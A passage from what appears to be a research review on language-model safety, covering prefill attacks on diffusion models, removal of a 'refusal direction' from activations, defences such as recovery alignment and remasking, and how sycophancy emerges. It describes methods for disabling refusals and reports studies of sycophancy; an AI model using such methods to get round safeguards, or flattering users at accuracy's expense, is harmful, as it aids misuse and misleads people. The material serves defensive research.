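|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 66 → 96 | 76 → 86 | 82 → 88 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 72 → 96 | 72 → 88 | 82 → 90 |
| LLaDA-MoE | 8 → 68 | 8 → 48 | 18 → 44 |
| Dream | 14 → 98 | 6 → 32 | 36 → 52 |

The arrows run from the rate with text only after the answer to the rate with text on both sides. We can learn little about the size of the effect from LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5, because text after the answer is enough to bring their rates close to the maximum. The rates for LLaDA-MoE and Dream have more room to rise, and the differences between orders are large for both models.

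Poor writing could produce the same differences. Mo and colleagues attribute the low harmful-answer rate of random order to worse writing, and they report that right-to-left answers were also poor in their privacy and fairness tests. If only 52% of Dream's right-to-left answers were usable, its 52% harmful-answer rate with text on both sides would mean that every usable answer was harmful. The 16-point rise would then have been limited by the quality of the writing, not by any resistance to the opening. The published rates do not separate refusals from garbled answers, so this explanation remains possible.

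The experiment also never supplies text before the answer without also supplying text after it. The rise of 50 or 15 points therefore measures what an opening adds when text after the answer is already influencing the model, and that influence differs between orders. The sampler also worked in blocks of 64 tokens. If the blocks ran from left to right, as they usually do in LLaDA, the "right to left" order still completed the first quarter of the answer before starting the next. Block size made little difference, however. With blocks of 16 to 128 tokens, an opening added 26 to 30 points to LLaDA's rate in left-to-right order and never more than 8 in right-to-left order.

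Even adding text that warns against a request can make a model less safe. When such a warning followed the blank answer, LLaDA's average rate on AdvBench rose from 3% to 36%. The added text seems to matter partly because it implies that an answer came before it, and the model then writes one that fits. The longer texts were often less effective in LLaDA, which sometimes wrote about their subject instead of answering the request.

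Mo and colleagues also found the problem beyond small research models, in Mercury Edit 2, a commercial diffusion model from Inception that can fill gaps in existing text. Without added text, it gave no harmful answers to requests from AdvBench or JailbreakBench, but with text added before and after the answer, it gave harmful answers 70% of the time on AdvBench and 74% on JailbreakBench.

On balance, sensitivity to supplied text seems to depend partly on the order of generation. A stronger test would first train one model to write competently in both directions, then supply only an opening, run the model in each direction, and count refusals, harmful answers and unusable answers separately.

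### How much depends on the sampler

Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue in *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models* that the sampler affects safety separately from what the model has learned. They compared autoregressive and diffusion sampling and tracked internal signs of refusal at each generation step. In some harmful answers, the model's internal state moved partway back toward refusal, but the text didn't show it. Two models could therefore represent a harmful request similarly and still refuse at different rates because their samplers commit to different tokens.

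In *TrustLDM*, the size of the sampler's effect on Dream depended on the text already in the answer. With the short texts before and after the answer, the same weights gave harmful answers 98% of the time when they generated tokens from left to right and 50% of the time when they generated the most probable tokens first. With the longer texts, the figures were 98% and 92%.

A sampler controls more than the order of positions. It also determines how much randomness enters the choice of tokens to commit. Li and colleagues found that LLaDA's usual rule of keeping the most confident predictions can discard a refusal that is only slightly less confident than a harmful continuation. They replaced the confidence score with

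(1 − α) · confidence + α · R,

where R is a random number between 0 and 1 and α sets the amount of randomness. Suppose the sampler can commit one of two tokens at different blanks, a compliant one with a confidence of 0.9 or an apology with 0.8. With α = 0, it always commits the compliant token first. With α = 0.5, the apology comes first about 40% of the time. Li and colleagues start with a high α and lower it to zero over the denoising steps, since the early choices have the most influence.

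More randomness lowered the harmful-answer rate but also made the text less fluent, as scored by a separate language model. Li and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between safety and quality. Mo and colleagues attribute the low rate of their random order entirely to poor writing. Both could be partly right, and the same count of refusals and unusable answers would show how much of the safety gain is real.

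He, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further and claim in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* that diffusion itself makes a model safer. They report that attacks built for left-to-right models succeed less often against diffusion models, but that the protection fails when the context around a request changes. They suggest that each denoising step moves the answer closer to a safe one. In one of their main comparisons, an attack succeeded 16% of the time against LLaDA 1.5, compared with about 50% in earlier work on Llama-3-8B. But they made LLaDA 1.5 write strictly from left to right, so this comparison does not support a benefit from a different order. Yamabe and Sakuma adapted the same kind of attack to diffusion models, and it succeeded 49.5% of the time against LLaDA 1.5 on the same benchmark, so at least part of the apparent resistance probably came from a poor fit between the attack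 and the model.

The proposed step-by-step improvement is also an assumption, and does not follow from how diffusion works. He et al. define an answer's distance from safety as the probability that it is unsafe, and assume that each step multiplies this distance by at most some number below 1. If that number were 0.9 at every step, 20 steps would shrink a distance of 0.8 to about 0.1. They estimated the distance by searching sampled answers for safety-related phrases, and found that it decreased for several attacks but stayed high for the most successful one. LLaDA also cannot remove a token once it is fixed, and Yamabe and Sakuma's results show that a few harmful tokens can remain through more than a hundred later steps.

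Letting the sampler change tokens it has already fixed might help. Li and colleagues combined randomness early in sampling with a check after each block of text. If the model's internal state was far from its state on the plain request, the sampler blanked out suspicious tokens and filled them in again. Across four diffusion models and six attacks, the average harmful-answer rate fell from 47.9% to 14.7%.

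*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reopens tokens, while pushing the model's activations toward safer answers. This roughly halved LLaDA's average rate on three benchmarks, including a drop from 50.4% to 24.9% on HarmBench, and it also helped when the opening of the answer was supplied. Both methods change something besides revision, so neither result shows what revision achieves alone. DiffusionGemma can replace accepted tokens, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, so researchers could study this question by comparing it with Gemma 4 on the same supplied text.

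### Training on answers that are already partly harmful

Yamabe and Sakuma trace the weakness to where safety training starts. A diffusion model normally learns to produce a safe answer from a fully blank one. This makes a harmful answer less likely from a blank start, but does not directly limit its probability once some harmful tokens are in place.

Suppose harmful tokens appear early in one of every 1,000 answers, and the model then completes a harmful answer 90% of the time. These cases add only 0.09 percentage points to the overall harmful-answer rate. Training that measures the overall rate therefore has almost nothing to correct and can leave the 90% rate unchanged. Qi and colleagues described the same gap for left-to-right models.

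In their remedy, recovery alignment, Yamabe and Sakuma place some tokens of a harmful answer among the blanks, let the model complete the text, and use reinforcement learning to reward safe and useful completions. They start with few harmful tokens and add more during training, because starting with many makes the task too hard. When they added too many, the model learned to earn the reward with meaningless text.

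The table shows LLaDA's harmful-answer rate, in percent, by the number of harmful tokens in the answer. The second row shows the rate with Xie and colleagues' method, which trains LLaDA to refuse in the middle of an answer.

| Training | None | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaDA | 2.0 | 17.3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 88.7 | 96.7 |
| Refusals in the middle | 0.0 | 6.0 | 24.0 | 46.0 | 79.7 | 94.7 |
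| Reinforcement learning from blank answers | 1.7 | 7.3 | 22.0 | 49.0 | 76.7 | 92.3 |
| Recovery alignment | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 50.7 |

The last two rows use the same reinforcement learning but differ in whether training includes partly harmful answers. With 16 harmful tokens, the rate is 76.7% without such examples and 8.3% with them. Training the model to refuse mid-answer gives results close to training from blank answers, which suggests that where the refusal occurs matters less than whether the model was trained to recover.

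Even after recovery alignment, when a quarter of the answer is already harmful, the model completes it harmfully half of the time, and there may be no sensible way to turn such a text into a refusal. The training also lowered the success rates of three attacks on LLaDA that work through conversation alone, but they remained between 10% and 72%. General ability hardly changed, with the average score on eleven benchmarks going from 52.2% to 52.6%, though the score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 22.0% to 17.1%.

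Almost the same remedy worked for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a left-to-right model that Qi and colleagues trained on refusals that follow a harmful opening. Left-to-right models need training to recover from harmful openings, while diffusion models need it for harmful tokens anywhere in the answer. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) extends this principle by training a diffusion model to stop when harmful content appears, in any decoding order and at any step.

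### Verdict on prefill sensitivity

Refusals are sensitive to text already in the answer even without left-to-right generation. Tokens that are in place before the model fills in the rest affect whether it refuses, even when they are in the middle of the answer or at random positions. The effect appears in LLaDA, which was not adapted from a left-to-right model, and Mo and colleagues found it in all six generation orders. However, its strength varied, and adding an opening raised the harmful-answer rate by 15 to 50 points depending on the order.

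The cause of the opening's extra influence is less certain. Wang and colleagues' results are compatible with a positional effect, but their models wrote roughly from left to right. The right-to-left results suggest that generation order accounts for at least part of the influence. This conclusion is tentative because the text was poor and the opening was not tested on its own.

This weakness seemed limited to the first few words of an answer because autoregressive models accept supplied text only at the start. Protecting only the opening may be adequate for them, but a diffusion model that accepts text anywhere needs protection throughout the answer.

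## Refusal as a direction inside the network

Howard and colleagues could predict from a model's activations at the end of the prompt whether it would refuse, before it had written a word. If part of the decision forms that early, the order in which the model writes its answer should matter less for that part. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced refusal to one direction in the activations of 13 left-to-right chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Researchers have since looked for such a direction in diffusion models and in recurrent networks.

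### Finding, removing and adding the direction

At each token, a transformer keeps a list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. The list can be treated as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens, the fixed markers that the chat format places between the instruction and the answer. For a given layer and token, the refusal direction is the difference between two averages:

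r = mean of x over harmful instructions − mean of x over harmless instructions,

where x is the residual stream. Let r̂ be r divided by its length. Removing the direction from an activation means subtracting the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂.

Adding the direction shifts the activation toward the harmful average:

x′ = x + r.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, averaging (4, 3) on harmful instructions and (1, −1) on harmless ones. Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average has a component of 4.8 along r̂, and removing it leaves (1.12, −0.84), close to the harmless average. Adding r to the harmless average gives exactly the harmful one.

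Each layer and token yields its own candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that best suppressed refusals when removed and produced them when added, while changing little else. They removed it at every layer and token but added it at only one layer. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests that they had nearly always refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

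This contrast does not fully separate refusing from recognising harm, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead compares prompts the model refused with those it did not, which better fits the name "refusal direction".

### Evidence for more than one direction

The original results already suggested that one direction is not the whole mechanism. With the direction removed from its weights, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default one. Apparently, the model could still refuse without the direction if its system prompt encouraged it to. Qwen 7B showed no such recovery, giving harmful answers to 74.8% of requests without a system prompt and 79.2% with its default one.

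*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Random directions in so many dimensions would have a similarity near 0, so the 11 directions are related but distinct.

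Adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mainly changed how the model worded its refusal. Removing a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were human. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into simpler features and found a core shared by many kinds of refusal, plus features specific to each kind. A shared core would explain why one direction can control so much of the models' refusal behavior.

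Two other papers also limit the single-direction account. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that even five directions together don't fully capture refusal outside safety. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that a written chain of thought disrupts simple steering, perhaps because the reasoning the model has already written also influences whether it refuses. All this work used left-to-right models. A fair test of diffusion models should therefore measure whether one direction has a similarly large effect on safety refusals, not whether it explains every refusal.

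### One direction in LLaDA

Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, ran this test on LLaDA-8B, LLaDA 1.5 and MMaDA. They used the same formulas and nearly the same data as Arditi and colleagues, but dropped harmful instructions that the model had not refused. They computed the direction from a single pass over the prompt, without any answer or blanks, and removed it at every layer, token and denoising step.

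They also considered template tokens that come before the instruction. In a left-to-right model, these tokens cannot yield a refusal direction because the causal mask hides the instruction from them. Their activations are the same for every prompt, so the difference between the averages is exactly zero. Researchers studying such models therefore search after the instruction. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found its best directions at the last token before the answer in Gemma 2 2B, the fourth from last in Llama 3.2 3B and the eighth from last in Qwen 3 8B. LLaDA has no causal mask, so a token before the instruction can carry information about it. With 13 template tokens and 32 layers, LLaDA has 416 candidate directions.

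The table gives results, in percent, on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Responses counted as refusals if they contained a phrase from a list of stock refusals, and Llama Guard 2 classified responses as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Measure | No removal | Direction from before the instruction | Direction from after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Refusal phrases | 97 | 4 | 0 |
| LLaDA-8B | Judged safe | 99 | 19 | 16 |
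| LLaDA 1.5 | Refusal phrases | 98 | 6 | 7 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | Judged safe | 100 | 20 | 19 |
| MMaDA | Refusal phrases | 26 | 12 | 16 |
| MMaDA | Judged safe | 50 | 25 | 31 |

In both LLaDA models, removing one direction nearly eliminates refusals, and it makes little difference whether the direction is taken from before or after the instruction. The evidence from MMaDA is weaker because the model refused only 26% of requests to begin with. The drop to 16% is within the margin of error for 100 requests.

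Removing the direction does more than suppress an apology. When Shnaidman and colleagues instead started LLaDA's answers with an agreeable phrase, no stock refusals remained, but 57% of the answers were still safe, compared with 16% when they removed the direction. The direction also worked across languages. When they found it with English prompts and removed it while LLaDA answered Chinese ones, 31% of the answers were safe. When they found it with Chinese prompts and removed it for English ones, 9% were safe.

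The experiment had no control that removed a random direction. For the LLaDA models, the many unsuccessful candidates partly make up for this, since only directions from certain tokens and middle-to-late layers made the answers much less safe. In MMaDA, directions from almost any token or layer did so, which makes its result harder to interpret. Steering may also have damaged the text. In one printed example, LLaDA 1.5 no longer refuses a request about stealing hospital records, but it responds with advice on where to place a fire alarm, which would be useless to an attacker.

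### When and where removal works

Removing the refusal direction had the most effect in the first denoising steps. LLaDA generated its answers in blocks, and removing the direction only in the early steps of the first block worked about as well as removing it in the early steps of every block. Removing it only in the last steps did little. This fits the earlier finding that LLaDA's refusals depend on the tokens it commits first, since later changes to the activations cannot undo those tokens.

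Most of the effect came from removing the direction at the prompt's tokens. Removing it only at the answer's positions barely changed LLaDA's behaviour. Layers 9 to 24 accounted for most of the effect, while removing the direction from only the first 16 layers had almost no effect. Removing it only at layer 23, where the best direction came from, was not enough.

*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* gives some evidence that adding a refusal direction reduces harmful answers. The method takes refusals and harmful answers to the same request, hides the same positions in both, and averages the difference in activations at the blanks to get the direction. During generation, it adds this direction at the remaining blanks, more strongly when the text so far looks harmful. Under an attack that surrounds the blanks with harmful text, removing the steering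 component from the full defence raised LLaDA's rate of harmful answers from 63.4% to 73.5%.

That gain is modest, and the attack is a severe test. Neither diffusion paper repeated the other half of the original experiment, which was to make a model refuse harmless requests by adding the direction. The adaptive method is designed to avoid causing such refusals, so it weakens its steering when the text looks harmless. Whether a single direction is enough to produce refusals in a diffusion model is therefore still untested.

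### General or inherited

*Consolidating Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that MMaDA also started from LLaDA's base model, so all three models in the removal experiment come from one pretraining run. That run started from random weights, so LLaDA's refusal direction must have formed during its own training, even if the model learned to refuse from answers that left-to-right models wrote.

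Dream could not provide such clear evidence because its training started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model, and was designed to preserve what those weights represent (*Dream 7B*, 2025). A left-to-right model uses its activations at one token to predict the next. Dream likewise predicts each blank from the position before it, rather than from the blank's own position, so that diffusion training disturbs the inherited representations less.

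Refusal-related structure seems to survive conversion. Besides Dream's 30.9% overlap with Qwen2.5 in safety-linked neurons, *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* found a 41.8% overlap in Fast-dLLM, another converted model. Unrelated models lack this overlap but could still refuse by the same mechanism using differently numbered neurons, because training from different random weights assigns functions to neurons arbitrarily.

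The weight changes that turn a base model into a chat model can also work in a converted model. In *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) subtracted the weights of the base Qwen2.5-7B from those of its instruction-tuned version and added a scaled copy of the difference to the base version of Dream. Dream's score on a mathematics test rose by 19.4 points without further training.

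In a more controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 and Dream on the same mathematics examples. The two weight changes were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.009), but they produced much more similar changes in Dream's activations. Different weight changes can therefore have related effects inside the network.

Qin and colleagues studied mathematics, programming and instruction following, not refusals. But the tuned Qwen2.5-7B refuses most harmful requests, so the difference in weights must include what it learned about refusing. If adding that difference to the base version of Dream made it start refusing, this would show directly that refusals can be inherited. Researchers could then check whether Qwen2.5's refusal direction controls those refusals.

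So far, the adaptive steering method has been much less effective on Dream than on LLaDA. It roughly halved LLaDA's average harmful-answer rate but lowered Dream's rate on JailbreakBench only from 18.5% to 17.3%. Dream had less room to improve, and steering is only part of the method, so these figures are weak evidence about Dream's refusal direction. Removing that direction from Dream, as Shnaidman and colleagues did with LLaDA, would be more informative.

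### Why a copied direction fails

Shnaidman and colleagues also removed LLaDA's direction from Llama-3-8B, a left-to-right model, and saw no change in its refusals. They concluded that the representation of safety depends on the architecture, but the same transfer could also fail between two left-to-right models trained separately. Both could have a refusal direction with different coordinates in each, because the axes of a network's activation space are as arbitrary as the numbering of its neurons.

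A fairer test first works out how the two spaces correspond. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, did this between transformers and recurrent networks. They gave both models the same prompts and found the rotation R that best maps one set of activations onto the other:

R = the rotation that minimises ‖R·X − Y‖,

where X holds the first model's activations and Y the second's. They then rotated the first model's refusal direction into the second model's space and removed it there. The same procedure could be applied to LLaDA and Llama-3.

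### Recurrent networks

Testing recurrent networks can show whether the refusal direction depends on the transformer architecture. In an early test, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) added steering directions to the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV-v5 and to transformers of similar size. Steering influenced several behaviours but had little or no effect on refusal in the models with about 3 billion parameters. At about 7 billion, it affected refusal less in RWKV-v5 than in the transformer Llama 2.

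In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the recurrent models barely responded, but neither did the 3-billion-parameter transformer, so the result was weak evidence against a refusal direction in recurrent models. The researchers had tuned Mamba, RWKV-v5 and that transformer on general chat data, which may have taught the models little about refusing. They also measured refusal by which of two answer letters the models chose, not by what they wrote.

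Bosco and Srinivasan used safety-trained models. Falcon-Mamba-7B gave harmful answers to 10.5% of harmful requests, and removing its own refusal direction raised this to 41.5%. The table shows the effect of removing a direction mapped by rotation from the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, or a random direction mapped the same way. All figures are harmful-answer rates in percent. Zamba2 is a hybrid, with one row for removal from the output of its recurrent layers and one for removal from the output of its attention layers.

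| Model | No removal | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 44.0 | 9.0 |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0 | 54.7 | 32.3 |
| Zamba2, recurrent layers | 8.9 | 93.3 | 22.8 |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9 | 16.7 | 8.9 |

The effect is clear in Falcon-Mamba and in Zamba2's recurrent layers. It is less certain in RWKV-6, where removing a random direction also caused many harmful answers. The small rise in Zamba2's attention layers is inconclusive.

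The safest reading is that a direction separating harmful from harmless requests plays a similar causal role in each of these networks. Bosco and Srinivasan go further and conclude that all the networks share one representation of refusal, because a rotation cannot create a new direction. That is too strong, because a rotation in thousands of dimensions can turn any direction into any other. They also fitted theirs on harmful and harmless prompts, so it would tend to match up the main difference between those two groups in any pair of models that distinguish them. In support of their view, the rotation also worked on categories of harm that they had left out when fitting it, and failed when they paired activations from different prompts.

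They also argue that researchers must estimate the direction from each layer's own output, before it joins the residual stream. In Falcon-Mamba, strengthening a direction estimated from the residual stream mostly produced broken text. This requirement does not hold for all models, since Arditi et al. and Shnaidman et al. both estimated their directions from the residual stream and obtained large effects.

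### Verdict on refusal directions

The refusal direction probably doesn't depend on generating text from left to right. Removing a single direction disables most safety refusals in LLaDA, which never trained from left to right, and a similar direction affects refusals in recurrent networks, which have no attention. Neither left-to-right generation nor the transformer architecture seems necessary for the direction to exist. Researchers also find the direction from the prompt alone, before the model writes anything, so the order of writing cannot affect how they find it.

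The verdict is provisional because the diffusion evidence comes from one model family with its standard samplers, which write roughly from left to right. Researchers could test this further by removing the same direction while LLaDA writes from right to left or in random order, with a random direction as a control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing one direction does not test whether a network needs it. Researchers found several refusal directions in 2026, which is a reason to take this argument seriously for refusal.

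Two details of the finding depend on how the model works. Researchers have to look for the direction after the instruction only when the model has a causal mask, which LLaDA lacks. The strong effect of steering at early denoising steps appears to depend on the order in which the model generates tokens, since steering has to act before the model commits to the tokens that make an answer a refusal.

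## When an answer turns sycophantic

A model's activations at the end of the prompt already show whether it will refuse. Sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, may take longer to develop. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń, 2026) reported that it builds up gradually while a model writes its reasoning. All the models in the study write from left to right, so the build-up could come from adding each sentence to text the model can no longer change.

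The onset of sycophancy can mean the stage of training at which a model becomes sycophantic, the layer at which the user's view takes over, or the point in an answer at which the model sides with the user. Only the point in the answer could be an artifact of writing left to right. Diffusion models go through similar stages of training, and the layers run within a single pass, before the model has chosen a token. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun et al.) also counts the turns before a model gives in, which is possible for any chatbot, however it writes each message.

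### The stage of training

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, from five lineages of open models. Each lineage runs from a base model to a released chat model. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and read the probability of each letter just before the model would answer. The model's lead is how strongly it prefers its own answer to the suggested one:

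lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer).

The push is how much the suggestion reduces this lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50 and the suggested one 0.25, while a chat model gives them 0.96 and 0.02. The correct answer then leads by about 0.7 in log probability in the base model and 3.9 in the chat model. If the suggestion shifts both leads by 1.5 toward the suggested answer, only the base model changes its answer. Counting changed answers would make the chat model look less sycophantic, although the suggestion affected both models equally. In the real models, post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times larger.

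Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. They also ranked sources much as their released versions did, for example by giving more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons in each lineage and dataset, base and released models gave more weight to the same source in 196 of 200 cases.

Yao and colleagues tested whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects. After a correct answer, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They sorted the questions into fifths by how certain the model was of its answer. The three base models with usable replies abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers in nearly every fifth, and almost none in the fifth where they were most certain. The released models abandoned more than half of their least certain correct answers and 6% to 52% of their most certain ones.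 This tendency to give in was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, partly disagree. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, supplying each model's first verdict on a moral scenario and then having the user oppose it. They measured how much more often the model changed its verdict after this opposition than after a neutral remark. In most lineages, models gave in before post-training began. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, once instruction-like data was introduced late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, although pretraining also included some instruction-like data.

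Huang and Cai found that post-training mainly determines which questions a model gives in on. For Tülu-3 8B, the checkpoint from its own preference training removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting those questions, compared with 19% for a differently trained model from the same base.

A common explanation for sycophancy is that preference training rewards models for agreeing. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open models with three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

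The base models that Yang and colleagues tested gave up 59% to 78% of correct answers under pressure, which seems to contradict Yao and colleagues. The wording of the objection explains at least part of the difference, because Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B base. In Yang and colleagues' study, it changed its answer after 59% of the rebuttals. In Yao and colleagues' study, it switched about half of the time when the user named another answer but seldom when the user only expressed doubt.

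### The layer of the network

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers at which a user's opinion changes a model's answer. They put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average.

To follow the change through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. This shows which token the model would favour if it stopped there. At each layer, they scored option x by

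score(x) = (lₓ − l_min) / (l_max − l_min),

where lₓ is the option's logit, and l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest logits among the four options. Without an opinion in the prompt, the correct answer pulled ahead in layers 16 to 19. With one, the user's answer did, and it became dominant around layer 19. The KL divergence between the predictions with and without the opinion stayed near zero until it rose sharply around layer 23. *When Truth Is Overridden* concludes that sycophancy emerges in two stages, a shift in preference and then a deeper change in representation.

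The delay between the two stages could partly come from the measurements. If the four logits were 2.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 2.00, the leading option would score 1 and the others 0, although the preference is tiny. Such a small difference would barely affect the KL divergence. The causal evidence is also limited. Swapping in activations from a prompt without the opinion lowered Llama's sycophancy by 36%, but the swap was at layer 32, the model's last layer, which feeds directly into the answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about where the preference arose.

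Sycophancy may not begin at a single layer. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. The modes produced similar text but emerged at different stages of processing, and a linear classifier could separate them perfectly from layer 14 onward.

In the experiments on layers, the model answers with one letter, and Yao and colleagues also read their results from a single token. A model can therefore defer to a user without first writing any text that leads up to it, so a gradual rise in sycophancy during reasoning needs a separate explanation.

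### The sentence that changes the answer

Duszenko and colleagues studied four reasoning models. Three are versions of Llama-8B, Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.5B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The fourth, Falcon-H1R-7B, is a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers. The researchers kept only science questions that a model answered correctly more than half the time without pressure. Four turns of conversation established that the user was worried or had a personal stake. The user then asked the question and suggested a wrong answer.

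They located the change with counterfactual rollouts, meaning fresh continuations from chosen points in a finished chain of thought. At every sentence boundary, they had the model complete the text 20 times. The importance of sentence k is

importance(k) = share correct when continuing from before k − share correct when continuing from after k.

If 16 of 20 continuations are correct before a sentence and 5 of 20 after it, the sentence's importance is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. A sentence that scores at least 0.50 is a sycophantic anchor. A drop of 0.50 or more is over three standard errors, so chance alone would rarely produce one.

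In one conversation, the user mentions the tsunami that destroyed their grandmother's village and suggests that tidal waves and sedimentation are the most common events at the edges of tectonic plates. The model first favours the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, by about 220 to 1. It then writes a sentence that cites the destroyed village as a reason to lean toward the user's answer, and the odds become about 11 to 1 against the correct answer.

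The full set of rollouts covered 509 chains from the Llama-based model, 101 sycophantic and 408 correct. Anchors appeared in 87% of the sycophantic chains, while only 13% of the correct ones had a sentence with as large an effect. Sycophantic anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning, which suggests early commitment to the answer.

The number of anchors fits this picture poorly. The researchers counted 1,462 sycophantic anchors, or about 17 for each sycophantic chain that had any. Each anchor should lower the share of correct continuations by at least 50 percentage points, so the share would have to recover repeatedly, which would mean the model had not committed early. Chains that average about 20 sentences also hardly have room for so many drops and recoveries, unless the sycophantic ones are much longer.

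### How much the prompt already reveals

To find out when sycophancy becomes detectable, Duszenko and colleagues trained separate probes on the activations at the end of the prompt and at each of the 30 tokens leading to the end of an anchor. The table gives their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes so that guessing scores 50%. In the fifth column, a probe instead distinguishes sycophantic anchors from sentences that commit the model to the correct answer. The last column compares a probe with a classifier given only the words, with the importance threshold lowered to 0.2.

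| Base of the reasoning model | End of prompt | End of anchor | Rise | Sycophantic or correct anchor | Probe minus word classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 55.1 | 72.9 | 17.8 | 84.6 | +15.2 |
| Falcon-H1 | 66.7 | 78.4 | 11.7 | 79.3 | −8.7 |
| Qwen-7B | 63.2 | 74.1 | 10.9 | 76.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 | 73.8 | +2.9 |

Duszenko and colleagues describe the 55% to 68% at the end of the prompt as close to chance and conclude that the prompt does not determine sycophancy. That description fits only the Llama-based model. In the other three, more than half of the final advantage over chance was present before the model wrote anything. In Qwen-1.5B, it was 18.3 of the 26.8 points.

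The measurement method probably also causes some of the rise. The probes separate anchors from other sentences, but all sentences in a chain follow the same prompt, so activations at the end of the prompt cannot show which sentence will be the anchor. This is true even if those activations already determine that the model will give the user's answer. A fairer test would use the prompt to predict how often the model ends up agreeing with the user.

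The 30 tokens before the end of an anchor cover only one or two sentences, so some probes are applied while the model is already writing the anchor. Accuracy rose five to eight times as fast over the last five tokens as over the first five. This could be because a decision was forming, or just because more of the sentence was available to the probe. The word classifier did about as well as the probe for Qwen-7B and better for Falcon, so the words themselves were quite informative.

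### The result for the hybrid model

For Falcon, the word classifier reached 75.9% and the probe only 67.2%. Duszenko and colleagues suggest that the Mamba layers hold the information about sycophancy in their internal state, which the probe doesn't read. This is possible because a Mamba layer can store information for later tokens without passing it on immediately.

The probe may also have been faulty. The paper reports that probes at Falcon's layers 21, 27 and 34 scored exactly 50%, as a classifier would if it gave every sentence the same label. But a probe at layer 34 scored 79.3% when distinguishing sycophantic from correct anchors, so that layer contains relevant information. Probing the Mamba state could help decide between these explanations. Neither one would show whether left-to-right writing matters, since Falcon also writes from left to right.

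### What a gradual rise could mean

Each sentence a left-to-right model writes gives later sentences more text to build on. It also adds computation, because the network makes another pass for every token and can use those passes to compare the user's claim with what it learned in training. If the added text causes the rise in sycophancy, the effect resembles snowballing, in which early errors lead to more errors, and it should follow the order in which the model commits to parts of its answer. If the added computation is the cause, sycophancy should rise regardless of that order.

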